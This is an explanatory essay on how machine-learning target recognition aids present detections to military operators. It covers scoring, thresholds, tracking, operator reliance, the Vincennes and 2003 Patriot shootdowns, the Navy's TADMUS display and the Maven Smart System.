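# How Machine-Learning Target Recognition Aids Show Their Findings to Operators, and What Air-Defense Displays Teach About It

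## How a target recognition aid produces what the operator sees

A target recognition aid is software that finds and classifies objects in sensor data for an operator, who decides what to do about them. The data may be drone video, satellite photographs or radar images. The operator may be an intelligence analyst, a targeting officer or a member of an air-defense crew. In current military systems such as the US Maven Smart System, machine-learning classifiers find the objects, and the operator sees their results as boxes, names and numbers over an image or a map.

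Air-defense consoles assigned categories to radar contacts decades before machine learning did, and some had three faults. They showed a single category as though it were a fact, kept it unless someone objected, and didn't show the crew how the system had chosen it. Do displays built around machine-learning classifiers repeat these faults? And can anything a display shows help operators accept the aid's output when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong? The answers depend partly on what the software discards before the operator sees anything.

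### From pixels to a mark on the screen

A truck on a country road, filmed by a drone, might appear as a smudge of forty pixels by twenty. The detector isn't given the number or location of the objects in the frame, so it starts by proposing regions, which are rectangles that might enclose an object. *Soft-NMS* (2017) describes a design in which one branch of a neural network proposes the regions and another scores each region against the model's list of classes and adjusts its edges. A single image can have thousands of regions.

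Such a network can draw more than one box around the same object. *Learning non-maximum suppression* (2017) shows pictures of a detector's output before any clean-up, in which the same people are boxed many times and some of the boxes are badly placed. Our truck might have a dozen boxes on it.

A step called non-maximum suppression removes the extra boxes. It compares two boxes by their intersection over union, which is the area they share divided by the area they cover together. Two equal boxes, one shifted sideways by a quarter of its width, have an intersection over union of 0.6. If the figure exceeds a set limit, the software deletes the box with the lower confidence score, the number between 0 and 1 that the model attaches to a detection. *R2SNet* (2024), a paper on object detection for robots, points out that a badly placed box with a high score can eliminate neighbours that fit the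 object better, and that the rule ignores whether the remaining box has the right class.

The aid then applies a threshold, and any detection that scores below it never reaches the screen. Suppose the surviving box scores 0.52 for "truck", 0.41 for "bus" and almost nothing for the other classes, and the threshold is 0.35. The box passes because the usual test, as *RMOPP* (2021) explains, checks only the top class. A truck with no serious rival class would pass in the same way. *RMOPP* proposes testing the ratio between the top class and the others, which would distinguish the two cases. It also notes that engineers often choose the threshold from experience or a few trials.

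stanag4609's *Add AI detections as VMTI*, a public tutorial for a software library that handles drone video in NATO's format, shows the end of the process. VMTI, short for video moving target indicator, is the format's name for a detection record. The tutorial runs a small off-the-shelf detector over a sample clip, with the threshold at 0.35, and gets 1,155 detections in 488 frames. The player draws green boxes on the video and projects them onto a map. The demonstration uses only four classes (car, motorcycle, bus and truck), so a pedestrian beside the road would get no box.

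Other aids display less information, or different information. *Description of SIS-AOP Result Format V1.0* (Bray and Erteza, 2021) documents a Sandia National Laboratories tool that searches radar images for vehicles, culls the candidates, and reports each remaining one as a detection only, a class, or a specific vehicle type. An optional quality score measures how well the object fits the indicators for one type. It is not the probability that the identification is correct, and an object can fit several types strongly, or none.

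### What drops out on the way

The 0.41 score for "bus" is the easiest loss to overlook, and the software often still has it. KWIVER's *Detector Data Types and Related Algorithms* documents an open-source toolkit in which each detection can hold a table of classes and scores. A single command, "get most likely", returns the top entry, so a display built on that command shows only "truck", even though one more call would retrieve the rest of the table. In other systems the score is lost earlier. The *SAPIENT Interface Control Document*, a specification for networked sensors from the British defence laboratory Dstl, lets a sensor send its confidence for every class, for the most likely class only, or not at all. If the supplier chooses the second option, no display that receives the data can recover the score for "bus".

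KWIVER gives a detection a confidence of 1.0 when the detector supplies none, and *RMOPP* adopts the same convention. A "1.0" on a screen may therefore be either the detector's own score or a default for a missing one.

The aid drops detections that fall below its threshold, and the operator may not learn how many. ImpleoTV's *Supported MISB 903 (VMTI) tags* lists separate counts for the targets detected in a frame and the targets reported, so a display could indicate that it is showing 12 of 40. Under the Dstl specification, the module that collects the sensors' reports can adjust a sensor's detection threshold to reduce the flow when it receives more data than it can process in real time. The operator would then see fewer marks even if nothing on the ground had changed.

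A detector of this kind works frame by frame, so separate software must join its detections over time into a track, the record of successive observations believed to be of one object. *Full Motion Video to Moving Features Engineering Report* (Beaufays, Stanbridge and Smith, 2021) describes a fairly typical method. The software uses the truck's speed and bearing to predict where it will be next, searches within a set radius of that point, and adds the detection it finds there to the track. If it finds none, perhaps because the truck is under a bridge, it keeps the track open for a while in case a later detection matches. A wider radius makes it easier to follow a truck that turns or brakes, but risks mixing up two vehicles. In that report's sample data, the detections were sporadic with long gaps, covered only some of the moving objects, and did not always fall on the roads.

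Tracking also brings back some of the weak detections. *ByteTrack* (2021), the method the stanag4609 demonstration uses by default, first matches high-scoring boxes to existing tracks, then tries to match the remaining tracks to low-scoring boxes. This lets the tracker keep following a truck that is half hidden, but part of an unbroken line on the map may come from detections too weak to have started a track.

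The class label can also change from frame to frame. Beaufays and colleagues note that a real car is unlikely to become a boat, but that an automatic classifier may well switch its label from one to the other. An extra processing step can assign one class to the whole track. This makes the display steadier, but if it shows only that class, it hides the evidence that the classification was uncertain.

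### Four outcomes and the threshold

Whatever the software does with an object, the result falls into one of four boxes. A hit is a mark on an object that really is of the class sought. A miss is such an object without a mark. A false alarm is a mark on something else, and a correct rejection is something else left unmarked. (For raw detectors the last of these is awkward to count, since nearly every patch of empty field is a correct rejection. It is easier to count over a fixed set of objects.)

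Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. *A Hybrid Approach To Real-Time Multi-Object Tracking* (2023) notes that a box with a low score may still contain a real object, and that accepting such boxes raises the detection rate but also lets in false positives. To illustrate the size of the effect with invented numbers, suppose an aid examines 1,000 vehicles, of which 50 are missile launchers, a base rate of 5%.

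| Threshold | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | Share of marks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 35 | 15 | 19 | 931 | 65% |
| 0.35 | 46 | 4 | 95 | 855 | 33% |

Which row is better depends on the operator's task, not on any property of the classifier. An analyst screening a port for launchers may put up with 95 false alarms to avoid missing 11 more launchers, while a crew with seconds to decide whether to fire may weigh those errors differently. The last column depends on the base rate as much as on the software. If only 5 of the 1,000 vehicles were launchers, the same aid at the lower threshold would produce about 5 hits and 100 false alarms, and fewer than one mark in twenty would be right.

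### Calibrated scores and calibrated trust

"Calibration" means two things in this field, and writers do not always say which they mean. Applied to a model, it means that scores match how often detections are correct, so about 80% of detections scored 0.8 are correct. Many detectors fall short of this. *R2SNet* treats it as well known that confidence scores may not reflect the likelihood of being correct, and KWIVER does not restrict class scores to the range from 0 to 1, because detectors compute them in different ways.

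A person's calibration concerns trust. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, trace the idea through the 1990s, when John Lee and Neville Moray described it as the correspondence between a person's trust in automation and what the automation can do. A model and its operator are not necessarily both well calibrated. One operator may treat every box as fact even though the model's scores are well calibrated, while another may have learned from long use that a poorly calibrated model's detections scored at 0.9 are correct only about half the time.

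### Reliance, and how experiments measure it

Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior, so an operator who distrusts the aid may still rely on it for lack of time. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on the subject, distinguishes the two for that reason. Appropriate reliance avoids both over-reliance, which is accepting the aid's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance, which is rejecting it when it is right.

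Over-reliance is commonly explained by automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the automation did not flag. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that it can lead otherwise knowledgeable people to make obvious errors, and use Army and Navy air-defense incidents as one of their case studies. However, an operator who accepts a wrong label after carefully examining a blurred image is counted as over-relying without having shown any bias. Automation bias can also occur when there is no label to accept or reject, as when a truck scores 0.31, gets no box, and is missed by an operator who would have spotted it unaided.

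To measure reliance, most experimenters have people answer alone, then show them the aid's answer and let them revise. The simplest statistic is the switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed to the aid's answer. For estimates on a continuous scale, such as a count of vehicles in a convoy, a counterpart called weight of advice measures how far people move towards the aid's figure. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that such measures describe reliance without showing whether it was appropriate. To show that, the experimenter must separate switches to correct advice from switches to wrong advice.

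*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lays out the cases. When the person starts out wrong and the aid is right, switching is correct reliance on the AI and refusing to switch is incorrect self-reliance. When the person starts out right and the aid is wrong, holding firm is correct self-reliance and switching is over-reliance. Two ratios follow, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives in equivalent form:

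relative AI reliance = correct switches ÷ (correct switches + incorrect refusals)

relative self-reliance = correct refusals ÷ (correct refusals + incorrect switches)

Two hypothetical operators each disagree with the aid on 100 images. The aid is right on 50 of them and the operator is right on the other 50. The first operator switches to the aid's answer 45 times when the aid is right and 5 times when it is wrong. The second switches 25 times in each situation. Both have a switch fraction of 0.5, but the first scores 0.9 on both ratios, while the second scores 0.5 on both, the same as expected from tossing a coin.

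The ratios leave out every case in which the operator and the aid agreed from the start, because agreement cannot show whether the operator was relying on the aid. This is reasonable when measuring reliance, but it excludes cases in which both mistake a bus for a military truck, an error that endangers the people on the bus. Evaluators should therefore also use a simpler test that compares the accuracy of the operator alone, the aid alone and the two together. If the operator gets 75% right, the aid 85% and the pair 82%, the operator does better with the aid, but the pair does worse than the aid alone. Researchers use the term "complementary performance" for cases in which the pair is more accurate than either alone.

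Most of this evidence comes from conditions quite different from those in a targeting cell. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices and 7 simulated the AI. Twenty used the answer-first procedure, and only four showed the advice alongside the task from the start (some papers ran both). A target recognition aid usually has its box on the image when the operator first looks, so there is no unaided answer to compare with the final one. Asking for one in an experiment may itself change how people treat the aid.

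## What air-defense displays got wrong, and the Navy's redesign

An air-defense crew usually can't see the aircraft it has to judge. Nearly everything the crew knows comes from the console, which may have categorized the aircraft before anyone looks at the screen. Two cases with long public records show how this can go wrong. In 1988, the US Navy cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down a British jet and then a US Navy jet. People who have studied these cases disagree about how much to blame the displays.

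### The airliner on the *Vincennes*'s consoles

On the morning of July 3, 1988, the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus, took off from Bandar Abbas and headed towards the ship. The *Vincennes* carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar, classifies them and matches them with weapons. Its crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter, tried and failed to reach it by radio, and fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on board. According to *Machine Failing*, a study of how software contributes to military accidents, the decision to fire came four minutes after the aircraft appeared on radar.

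The captain, Will Rogers, had to rely on his officers, who incorrectly told him that the aircraft was sending a military identification code and that it was descending.

The code came from Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), a system in which an aircraft's transponder answers a radio query. A Mode II answer indicates a military aircraft and Mode III a civilian one. The airliner was correctly sending Mode III. Venturi and Troost (2005), in *An agile, user-centric approach to combat system concept design*, explain how the operator could still read Mode II. The console picked up answers from inside the tracking gate, a box on the radar picture. Selecting a contact with the trackball didn't move the gate, which stayed in place until someone moved it. The operator selected the airliner while the gate was still over the airport at Bandar Abbas, where an F-14 was sending Mode II, so the console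 showed the fighter's code while the operator was looking at the airliner. It gave no warning that the selected contact was outside the gate.

The displays also made it hard to tell whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Three large screens showed all the contacts, but the operator had to call up a contact's speed, range and altitude on a 12-inch monitor below. That monitor showed altitude only as a number, so the operator had to compare readings taken at different times, mentally or on a scratch pad, possibly in the middle of a battle. The range to an approaching aircraft falls steadily, and *Machine Failing* reports one theory that the crew mistook the falling range for a falling altitude.

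Another theory concerns the track number, the four digits crew members use to refer to an aircraft. The *Vincennes* shared its radar picture with a nearby frigate, USS *Sides*. The *Vincennes* had the airliner as track 4474, while the *Sides* had entered it as 4131. *Machine Failing* summarizes a reconstruction from Dotterway's *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (1992), in which Aegis may have automatically switched the airliner to the frigate's number. Moments later, Aegis was using 4474 for a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Anyone on the *Vincennes* who then asked about 4474 would have received accurate data about the descending Navy aircraft instead of the airliner.

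This would explain why several people reported a descent, but it remains a reconstruction. *The Vicennes incident*, a later study, also re-examined the inquiry's unclassified data to assess how far the mix-up of numbers could have been a factor. A Navy commander writing for the U.S. Naval Institute instead says the track numbers were merely similar, and blames a display designed for low bandwidth and limited computing power.

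### Did the equipment work?

The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had given the crew accurate data (Department of Defense, *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*, 1988). The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares Fogarty's findings with the first public account, from Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Crowe had said the plane was diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, at more than 500 miles an hour, outside its normal air corridor. Fogarty found that it was at 10,000 feet and climbing, at no more than 475 miles an hour, inside the corridor.

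If the data were right, the crew must have gone wrong somewhere between the screen and the captain. The official explanation was stress combined with "scenario fulfillment", in which trained people who expect an attack unconsciously misread information that doesn't fit. The crew had reason to expect an attack because it was already in a gun battle, intelligence had warned of an assault that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, USS *Stark*, the year before.

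The critics reply that a system can hold accurate data and still make it very hard to use. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, had served in Vietnam on ships with forerunners of the system. In the 1970s he argued for an indicator showing how fast altitude was changing. He argued so hard that he screamed at his boss, but he lost. Hindsight can't explain his objection, because he made it years before the shootdown. After the shootdown, the psychologist Richard Pew told Congress that designers decide what to automate while they are setting a system's basic architecture, and that they need better methods for considering operators at that stage.

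The inquiry and the critics can both be right about altitude, because Aegis had the correct figure but its display made it hard to work out whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. The identification code is harder to reconcile with a finding that the equipment worked. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian and ascending. According to Venturi and Troost, an Aegis console showed a military code to an operator who had selected that same aircraft. An engineer could call this correct operation, since the gate reported the code it received from where it was pointed, but that is a poor standard for a display people use to decide whether to fire.

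The case against the display has weak points. The console on the *Sides* clearly showed Mode III, but Venturi and Troost report that the frigate's commander doubted his own reading because he assumed the more advanced cruiser couldn't be wrong. Changing the altitude readout would not have corrected that assumption. *Machine Failing* cites a press investigation in which a fellow officer recalled that the *Vincennes*'s tactical officer was uncomfortable with computers and stuck notes on his screen. The tactical officer might have ignored a better display too. Venturi and Troost write at one point that the altitude display and the IFF function caused the accident, which goes further than the evidence. Their statement elsewhere that better design might have prevented it is easier to defend.

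### Patriot in 2003

Patriot is the U.S. Army's main system against aircraft and ballistic missiles. Each battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers. On March 23, 2003, a battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. The software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the battery's operators believed they were under attack. The rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defense. A British inquiry found that they had about a minute to decide.

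Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16, whose pilot destroyed the battery with a missile. About a week after that, another battery shot down a US Navy F-18 and killed the pilot. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units in the campaign. Nine were successful engagements of ballistic missiles, and two (18%) were against friendly aircraft. *Machine Failing* includes the F-16 incident and so counts three out of 12 as involving friendly aircraft.

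A Patriot crew can engage targets in semi-automatic or automatic mode. In semi-automatic mode, the software classifies tracks and ranks the threats, but the system fires only if an operator authorizes the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it.

John Hawley, an Army psychologist, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s and later examined the 2003 losses for the Army. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he writes that a contractor's engineer told him Patriot's automatic logic was adapted from Safeguard, a system of the early 1970s meant to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, among airliners, friendly jets and clutter, where the software is much more likely to misclassify something. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army told crews not to use automatic mode. This changed because ballistic missiles arrive too fast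 for people to control each step. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 also gave the Army great confidence in it. Kahn and colleagues found that by 2002, official guidance made automatic engagement the default.

A precaution led to the loss of the F-18. After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second check before any shot, so they put the launchers on standby but left the batteries in automatic mode. The software could still start an engagement, but no missile would fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. The control for readying a launcher could therefore now fire its missile, though its name hadn't changed.

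Then the screens showed a ballistic missile that didn't exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference, and *Machine Failing* adds that Patriot radars operating close together and following the same aircraft could produce such tracks. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only that the batteries should prepare. He either didn't know they were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure, and his order removed the last obstacle to a shot the software had already chosen. The first available launcher fired an interceptor, which switches on its own seeker as it nears its target. While searching for the ballistic missile, the seeker found the F-18 instead.

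An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he hadn't stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley thinks this was unfair and an obvious case of hindsight. The Army also added a feature called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent explicitly to each engagement, according to Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). Weapon Safe serves the same purpose as the standby launchers without giving the word "ready" a second meaning.

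Hawley's 2007 report blames much of the crews' trust in Patriot's classifications on what the Army had taught them. Operational tests had repeatedly shown that Patriot misclassified tracks, but training and procedures didn't reflect this, so crews still thought the system wouldn't confuse an aircraft with a missile. Their organization prized quick reactions and "trusting the system without question", the training consisted largely of rote drills, and units tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. The Army's own board concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard.

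*Patriot Wars* reports that instructors have since taught trainees how to query the system to confirm or disconfirm a classification. This suggests that the console could provide more than the initial classification, at least to an operator who knew how to query it and had the time.

### Similar automation in two services

Aegis and Patriot automate much the same steps, and Kahn and colleagues compare them function by function:

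| What the software does | Name in Aegis | Name in Patriot | What is left to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects tracks only | Manual identification | Manual identification | Deciding whether each track is friend, unknown or hostile |
| Assigns that identity itself | IFF and identification doctrines | Automatic identification mode | Deciding what to do about it |
| Picks out the threats | Auto SM doctrine | Semi-automatic engagement mode | Ordering the shot |
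| Fires on threats that meet set criteria | Auto-Special doctrine | Automatic engagement mode | Stopping the shot |

An Aegis crew can also switch on a "drop-track" function, which removes tracks from the screen that meet preset criteria for false returns such as weather. The operator then never sees the removed tracks, just as an operator never sees detections that fall below a detector's threshold.

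The Navy and the Army operated their air-defense systems differently. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify a track, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warns them that the IFF equipment may be malfunctioning. The Army's guidance and drills favored speed and reliance on the system. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Navy built in a bias towards the human and the Army a bias towards the system, and that neither choice prevented a disaster.

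The comparison is good evidence that an organization's habits can matter as much as its equipment. It is weaker evidence about which habits are safer, since it rests on a handful of shootdowns in different wars against different threats. The 1991 manual also came three years after the *Vincennes* shootdown and may reflect lessons from it. The manual also has its own default, set by procedure instead of software, which requires crews to assume a contact is an enemy if time is short and no correct IFF answer arrives.

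Kahn and colleagues also treat the *Vincennes* as a case of bias against automation, in which a crew trained to be skeptical failed to take in what the system was showing. Venturi and Troost argue nearly the opposite, that two inexperienced crew members relied on the system too much. The identification code error supports Venturi and Troost, because an operator who reads the wrong aircraft's code off a screen and reports it has trusted the screen. The altitude report is harder to classify, because the crew may have misread the display or may have trusted a number that had come to mean something else.

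### How strongly the cases support each error

Most of the evidence that showing a single category as fact is an error comes from Patriot. The system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and a burst of interference as a ballistic missile, and each time the battery acted on the label. How far the display was responsible is less certain, because the published accounts describe the classification software and the crews' beliefs more fully than the symbols on the console. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, did list displays among the faults, along with Patriot's operating philosophy, protocols and software. A related problem occurred on the *Vincennes*, where the Mode II code appeared without any sign of its source.

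The F-18 is the clearest case of default acceptance. The software's choice took effect because nobody stopped it, and the person giving orders didn't realize the batteries were set to work that way. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed an engagement on a misidentified track. This must mean the Tornado, since Hawley places the F-18 batteries in automatic mode and no Patriot missile hit the F-16. If so, the Tornado engagement required the crew's approval, and they gave it. Hawley's explanation is that a highly automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. Current software with approve and veto buttons raises the same problem. The *Vincennes* is not an example of default acceptance, since her captain decided to fire.

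The *Vincennes* is the main evidence that displays hid a track's history. The strongest part of that evidence is the missing altitude trend, because an engineer with combat experience had asked for one. The renumbered track would be an even clearer example, since the system would have changed its own record without alerting anyone, but the evidence that it happened that way is weaker. Patriot adds little because its errors came from bad classification and false tracks, and a better record of a track's past might not have exposed either.

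No single accident shows all three errors, and the display was not the only cause of any of the accidents. Hawley traces the Patriot losses to what he calls undisciplined automation, in which designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operators without checking that people can do it. Patriot operators were left to watch for a rare mistake through long stretches in which nothing happened. The general who asked for Hawley's review described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

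### An experimental display

After the *Vincennes* shootdown, the Navy started a research program called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS. The program's main account of its new display is *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996), which misdates the shootdown to 1986 instead of 1988. A companion paper, *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996), also traces the program to the attack on the *Stark*, whose commander had held fire on an aircraft that seemed harmless. The attack killed 37 sailors, though the paper gives the number as 27. The Navy therefore needed a display that helped crews avoid both firing on harmless aircraft and holding fire on hostile ones.

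The researchers began by watching experienced officers work through demanding scenarios on the existing consoles. The officers forgot track numbers or mixed them up, recalling 7003 as 7033, for example. They confused climbing aircraft with descending ones and attributed one aircraft's past actions to another. Some kept their first assessment of a track through the whole scenario, regardless of new information. These errors closely resemble the ones on the *Vincennes*, though different crews made them in a simulator. This considerably strengthens the critics' case because it suggests that the 1988 mistakes weren't peculiar to one crew or one chain of coincidences.

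Hutchins and colleagues report that crews generally don't consider an aircraft above 20,000 feet a threat and take one below 10,000 feet more seriously. Many aircraft fly between those altitudes, where a single altitude reading is poor evidence either way. Flight 655, at 10,000 feet and climbing, was at the bottom of that range, so whether it was climbing or descending was more informative than its altitude.

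The new display was meant for the two people who decide whether to fire, the commanding officer and the tactical action officer. Its later version filled two touch screens. A small arrow next to the altitude figure showed whether the aircraft was climbing, level or descending, roughly what Jaffe had asked for two decades earlier. A panel called the track profile plotted the aircraft's altitude against its distance from the ship and marked the range of both sides' weapons. The panel replayed a track's history whenever an officer selected it, so an officer who had spent five minutes on another aircraft could see what this one had done in the meantime.

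The software still rated a track as a threat, a non-threat or unknown, but the "basis for assessment" panel listed the evidence for and against the rating, what evidence was missing, and what an officer would have to assume to accept it. For instance, calling a track a threat might require assuming that it carried a weapon. A commander who saw that assumption listed could send a friendly aircraft to look.

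Earlier research had found that officers assessed situations mostly by matching what they saw to something familiar, which accounted for 87% of the relevant exchanges of information. Building a story to explain odd or conflicting facts accounted for 12%. The designers made the arrow and the replay for quick matching and the evidence list for the slower story-building. They also decided that the display should leave as many decisions as possible to the officers and not filter the data heavily.

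Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, describe the redesign as favoring "status" displays, which inform people about the situation, over "command" displays, which tell them what to do. They acknowledge that several panels mixed the two, and cite the response manager as the best example. It showed each preplanned action as a bar running from the earliest to the latest useful moment, with a pointer marking how close the aircraft had come. This helped officers remember their next step, but seeing the time for each action run out may also push a hesitant officer to act.

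The redesign might have saved Flight 655 if the officer had selected the right track, because the arrow would have pointed up. But if the track number had changed, as Dotterway suggests, an officer who called up 4474 would have seen an arrow pointing down, correctly showing the descent of a different aircraft. The replay might have revealed the mistake, since that aircraft was over the Gulf of Oman. Unless the display also checked where the tracking gate was, the evidence list would have shown the Mode II identification code as evidence that the airliner was military. Showing history helps people who forget or miscalculate, but a reading attached to the wrong object needs a different remedy, such as the warning that Venturi and Troost propose.

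### The test with eight crews

Eight expert Navy teams tried the display in a simulator of a ship's combat center. Each team worked through four peacekeeping scenarios that were crowded with aircraft and deliberately ambiguous. The teams used only their usual consoles in two scenarios and added the new display in the other two. The researchers varied the order so that practice wouldn't favor either condition.

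Morrison and colleagues asked each team at set moments which tracks mattered most, and compared the answers with those of five independent experts. Teams with the new display identified significantly more of the critical aircraft early and midway through the scenarios. The difference had disappeared by the end, perhaps because the dangerous tracks were obvious by then. Teams with the display were also significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats. They spent less time passing sensor data to one another by voice, and needed fewer clarifications about speed, altitude and identity. The researchers conclude that the display improved the commanders' awareness of the situation.

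The results did not support one of the researchers' predictions, that better-informed teams would delay provocative steps such as issuing warnings or illuminating an aircraft with radar. Teams warned or illuminated the same number of tracks with and without the display. Several of the experts argued afterwards that these actions were a poor measure, because a commander might reasonably consider them inappropriate near a coast. They may be right, but the measure had looked suitable before the results came in.

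A more serious gap is that Morrison and colleagues do not report how many friendly or civilian aircraft were wrongly engaged, which is the kind of mistake that started the program. They write that the evidence list makes such engagements less likely, and the officers rated it highly for that purpose, but those ratings are only opinions. They also do not report how often the software's threat assessments were wrong, or how the teams responded when they were. The experiment therefore shows that experts noticed and countered threats sooner with the display than without it, but not whether they relied on it appropriately by rejecting its assessment when it was mistaken.

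The researchers also lacked the resources to test the panels separately, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the replayed history, the evidence list, or a tidier layout. Observers noted once a minute what the officers were looking at, which was the new display 66% of the time, mostly the quick-look panels in its upper half. The officers said the evidence list, in the lower half, helped substantially when data conflicted and they had time to read it, but a crew with four minutes during a gun battle may not have that time. The arrow's contribution is even less clear, because Morrison and colleagues describe it as part of a revised version built after the test and don't say whether the tested version had it.

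The officers asked, among other changes, to be able to override the software's threat assessments and priorities. They tended to settle one question about a track, such as its priority, and reason from there, so an assessment they disagreed with but couldn't change interfered with their reasoning.

The revised version also dropped a panel called "comparison to normal values", which checked eight properties of a track against the values typical of threats and non-threats, and colored a square for each to show a fit, a misfit or an unknown. Of all the panels, it came closest to showing how well an object matched a class. The officers didn't much like it and didn't use it as the designers had intended. But by moving the cursor over a square, they could see details they would otherwise have had to request by voice, such as the type of radar an aircraft was using and the missile associated with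 it. Questions about electronic signals were among those that fell most clearly during the test, and Morrison and colleagues attribute part of the drop to this readout.

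## Maven Smart System: from detection to target nomination

The Navy built its experimental display for two officers on one ship, whereas the Maven Smart System (MSS) has more than 100,000 users. The US military used MSS to plan strikes in its 2026 war with Iran. Pentagon officials and Palantir, the company that builds MSS, have shown enough of its screens for an outsider to follow an object from its detection on video to its listing as a target. They have shown much less of what operators can find out about how the object was detected.

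### The program and the platform

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to apply AI to drone video, which analysts were watching for up to 16 hours a day. Google worked on the project at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, which specializes in joining data from different sources, became the main industry partner. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), distinguishes the program, which develops object-recognition models among other things, from Maven Smart System (MSS), the software in which people see the models' detections and act on them. MSS also takes in much other data. The version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024.

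From 2022, two organizations shared most of the work. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes imagery, produced the recognition models, and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office paid for the MSS licenses. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes how the agency shares models and detections with partners, who use them in their own tools. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed MSS through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, found that several companies at a time also supplied recognition algorithms, which users could choose between.

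One group of people therefore often trains the classifier and another designs the screen, which can show only what the classifier passes on.

### Status in 2026

In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make MSS a program of record, a formal acquisition program with its own place in the budget, by the end of September. He also moved its oversight from NGA to the Chief Digital and AI Office. His memo promised rigorous testing standards and clear accountability, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) quoted an official in August as saying the department "is continuing to evaluate programmatic options". On September 22, Harper's *More than 100K personnel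 use Maven Smart System* (2026) still described the change as an order with a deadline.

Spending on MSS and its number of users are both growing. The Pentagon signed a $480 million contract for the system in 2024, raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion a year later, and asked for more than $1.5 billion in its 2027 budget to give more people access. James Mazol, a senior research official, put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September. All the US combatant commands use it. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the service opened it to every unit in October. NATO's own version reached full operational capability on June 22, according to Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*.

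Many of these users never judge a detection. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) describes MSS spreading into logistics, supply chains and budgeting, and the Marines now file routine situation reports with it. The group that checks whether a boxed object is really a truck must be smaller than the total, but the Pentagon's user counts don't list it separately.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that MSS and a companion data platform helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets in the Iran war. That is about 340 a day over the 38-day air campaign. These figures do not measure how often the software's labels were right.

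### From a box on the video to the target board

Stanley demonstrated MSS at a Palantir conference in March 2026. The transcript of his talk and the captions for the main screens in Flecto's *Multi-Domain AI* together give the most detailed public account of the steps an operator follows. The talk was also a sales pitch, and a former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that the video was an "extended Palantir commercial" that didn't lay out everything MSS does. *Palantir defends its role in the kill chain*, a report from the conference by the German technology outlet heise, noted that the success figures presented there lacked independently verifiable evidence.

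The process begins when a recognition model finds a vehicle in drone video and MSS draws a box around it. The box is yellow in CSIS's description and red in Flecto's captions. This may only reflect different screens or versions, but it matters if the color has a meaning. Wikipedia's article *Project Maven* describes yellow outlines for potential targets and blue ones for friendly forces or no-strike zones. Under that scheme, a yellow box around a truck marks it as a potential target. A classifier can learn what trucks look like, but whether a particular truck is a potential target depends on whose it is and what it is doing.

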